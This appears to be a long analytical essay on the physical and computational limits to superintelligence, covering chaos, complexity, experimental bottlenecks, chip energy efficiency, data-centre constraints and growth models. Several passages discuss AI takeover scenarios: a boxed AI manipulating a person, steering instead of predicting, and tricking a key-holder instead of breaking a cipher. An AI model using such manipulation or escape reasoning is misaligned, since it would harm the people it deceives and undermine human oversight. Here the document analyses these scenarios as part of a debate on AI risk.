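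## What greater intelligence cannot predict or hurry

A civilisation that used a star's whole energy output for computing still couldn't predict which day next year a storm will hit Lisbon, or find out this afternoon whether a new drug adds ten years to people's lives. Extra computing power helps very little with the storm, because tiny errors in the starting data grow until they ruin the forecast. It may not help enough with the drug either, because people have to take it and grow old before anyone can measure the effect.

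### How small errors grow

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. If two starting states differ by δ, then after a time t they differ by about

δ × e^(λt),

where λ measures how fast the system magnifies differences. A forecast stays useful until its error reaches some size Δ, so it lasts for

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Because of the logarithm, each extra day of forecast requires multiplying the precision of the starting data by the same factor again.

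Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated for the research group AI Impacts how far ahead a pinball's path can be predicted. The uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round disks on the table. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, which turns an error the width of an atom into one as large as a disk. A player who knows the starting position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Measuring it a million times more precisely, to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine bounces. Even if quantum uncertainty were the only source of error, the path of an 80-gram ball would become unpredictable after roughly 20 bounces.

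In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos limits what any mind that obeys physics can predict, however much computing power it has. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and every position in nature and could see the future as plainly as the past. Heninger and Johnson reply that such an intelligence would need perfect data. With slightly imperfect data, it could forecast a chaotic system only for a while, even if the laws of physics allowed just one future.

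Their everyday example is the weather. They say that simulations of the atmosphere become worse than historical averages after about 10 days, and that forecasts have improved at a steady pace while computing power grew exponentially, as a logarithmic relationship implies. Meteorologists have usually put the final limit higher, at about two weeks. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting data of past forecasts to fit the weather that followed, and a machine-learning model's forecasts then stayed useful for more than 30 days. Nobody can make that adjustment in advance, and such models may understate how quickly the smallest errors grow, so the limit is still uncertain.

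Averages are often predictable when details aren't. Nobody knows what the weather in Lisbon will be on 9 July next year, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson add that some chaotic systems lack even this regularity, because their long-run statistics either drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

The brain may be partly chaotic too. Single neurons and small networks of them sometimes behave chaotically, but nobody knows whether the brain as a whole magnifies atomic-scale noise into different decisions. If it does, even a superintelligence couldn't always predict how a person will react to what it says, which would make people harder to manipulate.

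Chaos also raises a difficulty for brain emulation that Chalmers's reply doesn't cover. He argued that an emulation needs to behave only as the person might have behaved. But modellers want to represent each neuron with a few numbers, and if the neuron is itself chaotic, a model that simple may not be good enough. They would then have to simulate its proteins, or possibly its atoms. That could require far too much computation to be practical, but it wouldn't affect machines that don't copy a brain.

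### Steering instead of predicting

Heninger acknowledges that good pinball players can get around his calculation. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flipper. Each catch removes most of the accumulated error, so the players don't need to predict where the ball would be after 12 bounces.

Several replies to the AI Impacts work argue that a superintelligence could act effectively despite the limits that chaos sets on prediction. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts these limits but denies that they would stop a machine from outsmarting humanity. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion thread *Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggests asking a machine for plans that "do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". The replies are right that control can be much easier than prediction. If an error grows fivefold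 between corrections, a controller can keep it in check by removing a little more than four fifths of it each time.

Chaos can even help a controller, since a small push may have a large effect. In the early 1980s NASA engineers sent an old satellite to a comet on very little fuel, because its path through the gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun was sensitive to small changes. According to Freeman Dyson, von Neumann hoped people would control the weather with small, well-chosen disturbances. The weather is much harder to control. NASA could track one spacecraft and correct its course along the way, but choosing a push that will turn away a storm two months from now requires forecasting the storm both with and without the push.

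Chaos rules out plans that depend on a long chain of events nobody can adjust. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a story in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation. This sets off events that no human could follow, and they end as the AI intended. No machine could plan that reliably, but one that could send messages, read the replies and change its approach wouldn't need to plan the whole chain in advance.

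### Problems that are too hard to compute

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also lists hard sudoku puzzles among its examples of chaos, because mathematicians can translate them into chaotic systems. Yet a laptop solves a newspaper sudoku in a fraction of a second. Sudoku becomes hard for computers when the grid can be any size, and computer scientists measure difficulty by how fast the work grows with the size of the problem.

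Mathematicians have proved that some problems are hard for everybody. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that finding the winner from any given chess position on an n-by-n board takes time that grows exponentially with n. No fast method works for every position on boards of every size, so a superintelligence couldn't find one.

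For most of the famous hard problems, nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of their size. NP is the class whose answers a computer can check that quickly, and it includes giant sudokus and many timetabling problems. If P equals NP, every problem with quickly checkable answers also has a fast method of solution. Most experts think the two classes differ, as did 88% of respondents in a 2019 poll by the computer scientist William Gasarch, but nobody has proved it. A superintelligence might one day settle the question, but it couldn't choose the answer.

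Even if P and NP differ, the consequences for useful problems may be small. It would mean only that every method for the hardest problems in NP is slow on some cases, and the cases people care about may be easier. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is at least as hard as anything in NP, but in 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points from a chip-making task, even though the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. Predicting how a protein folds is also this hard in simplified general models, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts most natural proteins well. Natural proteins are a favourable sample because evolution has kept chains that fold reliably.

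Ciphers are different, because their designers make them hard to break. To find a random 256-bit key by trying one key per operation, Lloyd's fireball would need about 10²⁶ seconds on average, or a few hundred million times the age of the universe. A quantum search would take far fewer steps, and nobody has proved that today's ciphers have no hidden weakness. But a clever attacker would probably avoid the search, as the pinball player avoids the bouncing part of the table, because it would be easier to trick somebody who has the key.

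### Amodei's limits on the power of intelligence

A scientist who wants a particular measurement usually has to wait for it. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012, after engineers had built a large enough accelerator. Many of them also expected the accelerator to reveal partners for the known particles, based on an elegant theory called supersymmetry, but none have turned up so far. When two theories fit all the existing data, scientists can work out which is simpler by reasoning, but they need new data to find out which is wrong.

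Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, discussed such delays in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and asked what would hold it back. An air force with plenty of pilots gains little from another pilot if it has run out of planes, and in the same way intelligence has diminishing returns when something else is scarce. He listed five limiting factors:

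- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists already have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict much further ahead than people can now.
- Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people slow things down, for example in clinical trials.
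- Certain physical laws "appear to be unbreakable". He mentions the speed of light, the minimum energy for erasing a bit and the number of transistors that can work reliably on a square centimetre.

Amodei therefore accepts known physical law. One reader, in GreaterWrong's *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objected that he assumes more physical limits than will apply, and cited reversible computing. That is a fair objection to his inference that the energy cost of erasing information limits how densely machines can compute. But reversible computing would not make cells divide faster, and his forecast for medicine depends mainly on delays of that kind.

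Amodei expected superior intelligence to speed up science, but not to transform the world within seconds or days, because building hardware and running biological experiments take time. Intelligence, he wrote, "isn't magic fairy dust". He found it equally implausible that data and society already limit progress so much that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. A large group of very clever people who could act in the world, he argued, would speed up work on hundreds of scientific problems. He expected the limits to loosen as machines invented better experimental methods, though he considered physical laws absolute.

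Amodei estimated that with AI, biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He thought that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, drives most of the field's progress, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. This suggests that ideas were scarcer than experiments, but Amodei picked his examples from successes, and a fair count would also include clever ideas that failed in experiments.

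He was open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. The first pace is at least as fast on average, but the two views are consistent if most of the delay is fixed. The first rounds of experiments take several years whatever anyone does, but after that many lines of research can produce results in parallel.

Moderna's Covid vaccine shows how much longer testing can take than design. Moderna settled on the design in January 2020, within two days of the virus's genome being published, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December. A machine that designed it instantly would have saved only two days. To save most of a year, it would have had to make the trials unnecessary, and nobody had a simulation of the human body good enough to replace them.

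### Whether Amodei has changed his mind

Amodei seems to have changed his emphasis more than his list of limits. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he repeats that the physical world's response time may limit powerful AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he is more hopeful about reducing one delay. He says drug candidates typically take seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process, and that AI simulation or analysis may soon replace some of the slow steps, such as toxicity testing in several animal species.

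In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei still expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. But he also says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. In a 2024 footnote, he had predicted that self-improvement would have a smaller effect than people imagine. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The two positions are compatible because the footnote concerned the speed of science outside AI. Experiments on AI run on computers and don't have to wait for cells, though they need chips and training time.

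### The case for needing fewer experiments

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think the need to experiment is a much weaker limit than it looks. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they start by conceding that faster thinking alone has limited value. Suppose a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast. In general, if thinking makes up a share p of a project and becomes s times as fast, the project speeds up by a factor of

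1 / (1 − p + p/s).

If 90% of a project is thinking, then even infinitely fast thought makes it only ten times as fast.

Yudkowsky and Soares mainly argue that a better reasoner can shorten the wait for experimental results. It may notice that old data already contain the answer, or find a quicker test. It can run many crude tests in parallel instead of one careful one, or combine several experiments and separate the results afterwards. It might also build faster equipment, such as a bacterium that makes a set of candidate drugs at once. It can sometimes skip a test by designing something that works whichever theory is true.

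Their best example is Einstein, whose general theory of relativity explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit before anyone measured the bending of starlight during the 1919 eclipse. They say the eclipse test took eight years. That counts from 1911, when Einstein's unfinished theory predicted only half the correct bending. He found the right figure in 1915 by further thought, which supports their case, but anyone who trusted his reasoning in 1911 would have been confident in the wrong figure.

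Yudkowsky and Soares also say, mistakenly, that engineers gave GPS satellites two clocks, one corrected for relativity and one not. An early test satellite, launched in 1977, carried a correction that controllers could switch on. Controllers left it off for about 20 days and measured the drift that Einstein's theory predicted. The engineers had allowed for both possibilities, as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, but they still ran the experiment.

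The Human Genome Project, another of their examples, finished two years early because its scientists kept improving the slowest steps. Two years out of fifteen is a modest saving. Later progress is stronger evidence that experiments for reading molecules can become enormously faster, since a machine can now sequence a person's genome in about a day.

Experiments that depend on what eventually happens to a person are harder to shorten. Doctors often measure a substitute, such as blood pressure instead of strokes, but the substitute can mislead them. In the 1980s they gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to save lives. When researchers later ran a trial, patients given one of two such drugs died at more than twice the rate of those given a placebo. A better reasoner might have predicted this from the data available at the time, but nobody has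 shown that those data were sufficient.

Simulation works best where people already know the rules. A chess program can become superhuman by playing against itself, and engineers have trained robots in simulation before using them in the real world. Nobody can accurately simulate cells, companies or governments, so a machine would need real observations to find out where its simulation of them was wrong. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that getting good at solving problems requires a source of problems, and that slow interaction with the real world is the only one. Chess is a counterexample, but the claim is more plausible for systems that nobody can simulate accurately.

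Amodei expects that, over time, machines will get round many of the bottlenecks he describes. A commenter on LessWrong, in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, doubts that anyone can be confident there are no ways to speed up or get round them, but Amodei didn't claim there are none. He and his critics disagree mainly about how long it would take.

There is very little evidence about how long AI workers would need to develop a particular technology. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It suggests choosing one technology, stating how many AI workers there are and how fast they think, and estimating how long they would need. The paper identifies only one person who has done this publicly, Damon Binder, who designed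 a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks. It identifies no such estimate for a new medicine.

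## How far today's chips, brains and data centres are from the limits

For fifty years nobody could check the Landauer limit by experiment, because the heat involved is so small. At room temperature, that heat is less than the energy of one air molecule's random motion. Physicists can now measure heat on that scale, so the limit is a well-tested standard for judging real machines.

### Tests of the Landauer limit

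In *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012) used a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre across, in water. A laser that switched between two points 10,000 times a second gave the bead two resting places, one for 0 and one for 1, with an energy barrier between them.

To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier over one second, from more than 8 kT to 2.2 kT. Then they pushed the bead towards the 1 position, wherever it had started, by moving the water past it, and raised the barrier again. A camera recorded the bead's position about 500 times a second. They calculated the heat from these positions and the force of the push, usually averaging over more than 600 cycles. In some cycles the bead took heat from the water instead of releasing it, but the average levelled off near kT ln 2.

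The heat released above the limit was inversely proportional to the length of the push, and the slowest erasures took about 40 seconds. Even then, about one erasure in twenty failed. These failures make the test a little less exact, because an unreliable erasure can release less heat. The theoretical minimum is 0.69 kT for an erasure that always works, but 0.37 kT for one that works nine times in ten.

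The result covers only the heat from the bead's motion, not the energy the apparatus used. The laser had a power of at least 15 milliwatts, so in 30 seconds it delivered about 10²⁰ times the Landauer limit. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) described the experiment more fully in *Information and thermodynamics* and reached the same conclusion.

Other groups have confirmed the limit with different memories. In 2014 Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer also moved a particle in much the same way without erasing anything, as a control, and found that this could be done with almost no work. So the heat came from the erasure, not from moving the particle. In 2016 Jeongmin Hong and colleagues measured the energy lost in resetting tiny magnets, which are much closer to a real storage device, and their result agreed with the limit within experimental error.

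Physical law doesn't require the long wait either. In 2021 Salambô Dago and colleagues used a small vibrating lever, which meets much less friction than a bead in water, and came within 1% of the limit in a tenth of a second. But a transistor switches in about a tenth of a billionth of a second, a billion times faster. Nobody has shown a memory that runs at a chip's speed and releases heat close to the limit.

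### The gap for a current chip

Nvidia's B200, an AI chip in wide use in 2026, performs up to 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and draws up to 1,000 watts, according to Nvidia's specification. Each operation therefore uses about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 155 million times the minimum heat released by erasing one bit at room temperature.

The chip's distance from the limit also depends on how many bits each operation erases. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers to get a 16-bit answer must erase at least 16 bits, but a real circuit also discards many intermediate results. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that a well-designed chip would switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for each operation on 4-bit numbers. They expect this count to rise with the square of the number of bits, which gives 480 to 48,000 for 16-bit numbers.

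| Assumption about erasure | Bits erased per operation | Energy used, as a multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Only the bits that the arithmetic must lose | 16 | About 10 million |
| One bit per switch, lowest estimate | 480 | About 320,000 |
| One bit per switch, highest estimate | 48,000 | About 3,200 |

The estimated gap varies by a factor of 3,000 depending on the assumption chosen, so doubling the B200's efficiency would make little difference by comparison. Nvidia's figures are for peak performance, but in practice chips often draw power while waiting for data, so the real gap is larger.

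In 2012 Bérut and colleagues wrote that silicon circuits used about 1,000 times the limiting energy per logic operation, and cited predictions that the circuits would reach the limit within a couple of decades. That now looks optimistic, because Ho and colleagues list at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules for switching one logic gate in a modern chip, about 35,000 times the limit.

### How much room ordinary chips have left

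The chips that companies know how to make cannot close most of that gap. Ho and colleagues tried to estimate the limit of improvement if engineers kept the present technology, CMOS, and optimised everything else for energy efficiency.

They considered two main costs. One is switching transistors. To be reliable despite thermal noise, a transistor needs perhaps ten to a hundred times the Landauer energy. The other is charging the wires between transistors, for which they use

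energy per operation = C × L × N × V²,

where C is the capacitance per metre of wire (how much charge it takes to raise the voltage), L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires charged and V is the voltage. Wires have become a larger share of the total over time, because transistors have shrunk but the capacitance of a metre of wire has hardly changed in fifteen years. Lowering the voltage would help most, since the energy depends on its square. Chips run at about 0.7 volts, and Ho and colleagues think that 0.1 volts is about the lowest practical value.

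"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" drew random values from plausible ranges for each quantity and got a typical limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. A chip at that limit would be 207 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, the leading chip in 2023. One standard deviation is about a factor of five either way, so "roughly 40 to 1,000 times" is a fairer summary than 207. Even this ideal chip would use about 74,000 times kT ln 2 per operation, though that energy covers all the bits the operation erases.

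The B200 performs about 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the H100, which leaves room for a further improvement of about 130 times. For 4-bit operations the remaining factor is about 520, because the B200 does 4-bit arithmetic only four times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, while Ho and colleagues' scaling rule would allow sixteen times.

The energy efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, ordinary chips would reach their limit in the mid-2040s if it is 207 times the 2023 level, or around 2037 if it is only 40 times. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and used about $3,000 of electricity in five years. If chips became nearly free, electricity would set the minimum price of computing, so the efficiency limit would matter to buyers too.

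### Reversible prototypes

Ho and colleagues leave out reversible computing, which could go beyond their limit but exists only as prototypes. In the 1990s, engineers at MIT built Pendulum, a small processor with reversible logic. In 2025, the start-up Vaire Computing reported that a silicon test chip had recovered part of the energy used in simple circuits.

Researchers at Yokohama National University have built a superconducting processor called MANA that loses very little energy when it switches. They estimated in 2020 that this type of circuit would be about 80 times as efficient as ordinary chips, even counting the energy needed to cool it to within a few degrees of absolute zero. But MANA works on only four bits at a time. It shows that switching slowly saves energy, but because it isn't fully reversible, it doesn't show that a computer can avoid the Landauer limit.

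None of these machines competes with an AI accelerator. To compete, a reversible chip would have to recover almost all its energy while running fast enough to be worth its cost, and nobody has demonstrated that.

### The brain's power and speed

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. At body temperature, that is enough power to erase at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second, but nobody knows how much computing the brain does with it. Neurons don't perform arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, so researchers have to estimate how much computation a computer would need to do the same work.

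In a 2020 report, Joseph Carlsmith compared several ways of estimating how much computing it would take to match the brain. One is to count the signals that arrive at synapses, the junctions between neurons, and multiply by a guess at how many operations each signal represents. Another is to see how much computing an artificial system needs to match a fairly well-understood part of the brain, such as the retina. He concluded that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second would probably be enough, given the right software, and that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to suffice. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed at less than 10%.

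This range is too wide to show whether brains or chips are more efficient. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ operations per second, the B200 does over four times as many operations per joule. At 10¹⁵, the brain is about 22 times as efficient as the chip, and at 10¹⁷, about 2,200 times.

OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 chips of the B200's generation in 2026 and draw about a gigawatt. At peak speed the chips would perform about 10²¹ operations per second. Because estimates of the brain's computing speed are so uncertain, that could match anything from 10,000 to 100 million brains. This compares only arithmetic, and the site would need suitable software to run even one mind.

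### Whether the brain is near the limit

Yudkowsky has put the brain about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit. Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computation, 10¹⁵ operations per second, gives a similar result, since each operation would then use enough energy to erase nearly seven million bits.

Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher who writes on LessWrong, thinks this comparison is misleading. He argued in 2022 that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of what is possible for a machine of its kind. His reasons were that a reliable bit needs far more energy than kT ln 2, that a synapse does something closer to multiplying than to erasing one bit, and that most of the energy goes into sending signals over distances. Cannell modelled a wire as a long chain of tiny steps, each needing enough energy to stand out against thermal noise. When he added up these energies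 for all the connections in a brain, the total was not far below the power a brain uses.

The LessWrong user DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain Is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that moving information doesn't erase it, so a signal needn't lose a fixed amount of energy for every nanometre it travels. Cannell partly answered this in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, where he also restated his case against a rapid intelligence explosion.

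DaemonicSigil is right about the physics. Light in a good optical fibre travels about 15 kilometres before half of it is lost, which would be impossible if a signal had to lose a minimum amount of energy every nanometre. But fibres and the devices at their ends are far larger than the connections between neurons, and nobody knows how to pack something like them into a brain's volume. Cannell may therefore be roughly right about what an engineer could do with slow, tiny, electrically charged wires, though that would be an engineering limit on one type of machine rather than a thermodynamic limit on all machines.

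The dispute matters because it bears on whether an AI could "foom", which Cannell defines as going from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours. He infers that if evolution has already brought brains close to the best possible hardware, a machine can't do this by inventing enormously better hardware. Some people make the stronger claim that the Landauer limit rules out a fast takeoff altogether.

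A limit on energy efficiency caps the work a machine can do per joule, but not how many joules it can use. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. Even if its computers were a thousand times less efficient than a brain, it could still do the work of 50,000 brains. Better software could also get more thought from the same number of operations.

In the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, first published in 2014, the writer Gwern Branwen makes a similar reply to critics with a broader argument, that extra computing power soon brings little benefit. Takahashi later argued much the same. Gwern answers that a machine can use more resources than a person, that constant factors matter, and that a small advantage in intelligence can have large effects, for example in a competition that the slightly better player nearly always wins. To rule out a superintelligence, a critic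 would have to show that the limit is close to human ability, not just that a limit exists.

Cannell's narrower conclusion is more plausible. A machine can't double its supply of chips in an afternoon, whatever physics allows, so a takeoff lasting hours would have to come almost entirely from software.

### What holds back data centres

Companies that build data centres are mostly short of things that factories and utilities supply, and which things are scarce changes over time. At the end of 2025, the most widespread shortage was of memory chips.

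An AI processor needs stacks of fast memory beside it to keep it supplied with data. The B200 has more than twice as much of this memory as the H100. In December 2025 Micron, one of three large makers, said it had sold its entire 2026 output of this memory. It could meet only half to two thirds of the demand from several important customers, and it expected memory supplies to stay tight beyond 2026. Its next American factory was not due to produce wafers until mid-2027. Memory is therefore probably the main constraint on the industry as a whole in late 2026, while electricity limits what companies can build at particular sites.

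Connecting to the grid can take longer than building the data centre. In 2024 Dominion, the utility that serves northern Virginia, warned that large new data centres might wait up to seven years for a connection. Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own power. Elon Musk's company xAI said it had built its first data centre in Memphis in 122 days, and it ran the site partly on gas turbines. But turbines are scarce, and by the end of 2025 the largest makers had sold most of their production for the next several years.

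Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, mainly because AI companies can afford to pay for it. On 2023 figures for the H100, doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of buying and running the chip for five years by only 9%. A company in a hurry will readily pay that much extra for gas turbines, solar panels and batteries, or to a factory that agrees to use less power at busy times. This is a good argument about price, but even a company willing to pay more can't immediately get a turbine that hasn't been built.

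| Constraint | Kind of limit | How companies can relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity supply | Engineering | Build turbines, solar panels and batteries |
| Memory chips | Engineering | Add production lines, or design chips that need less memory |
| Grid connection | Mainly institutional | Speed up approval, or generate power on site |
| Factory construction | Partly engineering, partly institutional | Order equipment earlier, and get permits faster |

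No law of physics sets any of these limits at their present level, but they can still be hard to remove. A memory factory takes years to build even when its owner has the money, the permits and a guaranteed buyer, and a superintelligence that wanted more memory next month would face the same delay.

### How delay limits a training run

More chips don't always make training faster. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how large a training run can be if it has to finish in three months.

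A neural network learns in steps. In each step it has to process a batch of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, before it can start the next batch. Within a step, the signal has to pass through the network's layers in order and then back again. Companies can divide a layer's work among thousands of chips, but each chip has to receive its data and do its share before the next layer can begin.

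If a network has L blocks of layers and each multiplication takes at least a time t because of these delays, a step takes at least 4Lt. The factor of four is there because each block needs two multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of text for each parameter, a rule that DeepMind researchers found in 2022 to make good use of computing power. A network with N parameters then needs 20N tokens, and with b tokens in each batch, the whole run takes at least

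80NLt / b.

They measured a delay of about 4.5 millionths of a second for even the smallest multiplication on one Nvidia chip, and doubled it to allow for communication between chips. For a network with 100 blocks, trained on batches of four million tokens, each training step then takes at least 3.6 thousandths of a second. Three months allows about two billion steps, enough to train a network with about 430 trillion parameters. That training run would use about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP (arithmetic operations), and adding chips can't raise this limit.

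Training becomes wasteful long before that. From about 10²⁸ FLOP, chips with ordinary connections would spend more and more of their time waiting for data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected the largest runs to reach this size around 2027 if they kept growing 4.2-fold a year. Faster connections already on sale could postpone the problem to about 10³⁰ FLOP.

The ceiling rises with the square of the ratio of training time to delay. Training for six months instead of three would raise it fourfold, and cutting the delay to a tenth would raise it a hundredfold. By the paper's estimate, a hundredfold gain is about the most that better connections could bring. Light travels 2.7 kilometres in today's delay of nine millionths of a second, much further than the width of a typical data centre, so most of the delay comes from electronics and software. At a tenth of the delay, light would travel only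 270 metres, so its speed would start to matter in a large building.

Beyond that, researchers would have to change the training itself. Larger batches would mean fewer steps, but above a certain size, adding text to a batch hardly improves each step. Wide networks with fewer layers would also help, though nobody knows how shallow a network can be without losing performance. Under more hopeful assumptions about both, the point where waste begins moves up by about three orders of magnitude. The estimates could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, because the calculation squares small errors in the assumptions.

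A training run at the delay limit would need nearly 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens, about 30 times Epoch AI's estimate of all useful, public, human-written text. Developers would probably run short of human text first, unless machines wrote most of the training material. The limit applies only to a single training run of fixed length. It doesn't restrict how many copies of a finished model can work at once, or how many separate attempts at a problem a model can make while it learns by trial and error.

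### Dettmers's physical argument

In December 2025 Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, published the essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do everything people can.) Dettmers is an expert on making AI run on less hardware. He accuses believers in superintelligence of treating intelligence as an abstract idea and forgetting that "computation is physical".

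Dettmers's main physical point is that arithmetic has become easier than moving data. A chip's small, fast memory sits next to the circuits that calculate. Larger memories have to be further away, so they are slower even when they use the same technology. Dettmers says engineers could easily build a chip that performs ten exaflops (10¹⁹ operations per second), but no memory could supply it with data fast enough. This agrees with the findings of Ho and colleagues on wires and of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph on training.

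He then claims that graphics chips can no longer improve in any way that matters. He thinks performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that designers have since relied on improvements they can make only once, such as faster memory and number formats that went from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4. He expected gains from connecting chips more cleverly to run out in 2026 or 2027, and said scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

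The B200 supports his view on output per transistor but contradicts it on energy efficiency. It has 208 billion transistors, 2.6 times as many as the H100, but does only 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic. Each transistor therefore does slightly less than before, and most of the gain comes from using more silicon. The B200 does 1.6 times as much arithmetic per joule as the H100, close to the 1.7 times that the long-run trend predicts over the two years between them. Energy efficiency was therefore still improving at about its usual pace, and Ho and colleagues estimate that it has much room to improve.

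Dettmers's wider principle is that linear progress needs exponential resources, so a self-improving AI would soon face the same diminishing returns as its makers. But the principle depends on how one measures progress. The number of transistors on a chip has grown exponentially for decades, as more researchers have worked on them, and this looks like linear progress only if each doubling counts as one step. Even if each improvement is harder than the last, as he argues, the principle doesn't show where the improvements end. It could justify expecting a slow takeoff, but not calling superintelligence a "fantasy".

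He also says that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food to support two larger brains. That may be true of people, but the limit doesn't apply to data centres, which run on electricity.

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and the AI company Together AI, replied a week later with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. According to Together AI's summary, *Research POV* (2025), he argued that companies leave most of their hardware's capacity unused. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak performance, and finished models often use less than 10% when answering questions. He added that a model reflects the capabilities of older hardware, because building new clusters and training on them takes time.

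Fu's figures show there is room for improvement, but they don't refute Dettmers. Going from 20% to 100% would give a factor of five. Training in a 4-bit format instead of an 8-bit one could roughly double that, giving the order-of-magnitude gain Fu hopes for. Each gain can happen only once. Chips used to answer questions are also often idle while waiting for data from memory, so part of the waste Fu wants to remove is the problem Dettmers describes.

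Dettmers and Fu agreed more than the titles of their essays suggest when they debated in January 2026. The notes to The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) describe them as agreeing that AI matters because of how people use it. Fu said that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had become good enough to help write the low-level code that runs graphics chips, which he called the "final boss". If so, AI can already help to recover some of the wasted performance, which is a modest form of the self-improvement that Dettmers dismisses. Dettmers also advised people to use agents or be left behind. His definition of AGI includes physical work, so a machine that surpassed every scientist but couldn't sew a sleeve would not meet it.

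Dettmers had suggested that Google's Gemini models might signal a plateau in late 2025. That now looks wrong, because AI systems have kept improving quickly in 2026, including at mathematics and programming. But it's unclear from these results how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better software, and only gains from larger training runs would count against his claim about scaling. His two-year limit runs until December 2027.

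## Growth equations that reach infinity and what stops them

Dettmers expects each advance in AI to take more resources than the last. Good expected each machine to be better than its makers at designing the next one. The same equation can describe both expectations with only one number changed.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Let A be some measure of capability, and suppose that it grows at the rate

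dA/dt = kAʳ,

where k is a constant and r measures how strongly existing capability helps to produce more. If r is 1, capability grows like money at compound interest. The solution is the exponential A = A₀e^(kt), which doubles at regular intervals and is finite at every date. If r is greater than 1, integrating the equation gives

A = [A₀^(1−r) − (r−1)kt]^(−1/(r−1)).

The quantity in square brackets shrinks steadily until it reaches zero at the time

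t* = 1 / [(r−1)kA₀^(r−1)],

and A goes to infinity there. This is hyperbolic growth.

Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before it. If r is 2, each takes half as long, so all of them together take only twice as long as the first. If r is 1.1, each doubling is only 7% shorter than the last, but growth still reaches infinity, in about 30 years if the first doubling takes two. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so growth keeps slowing down but never stops.

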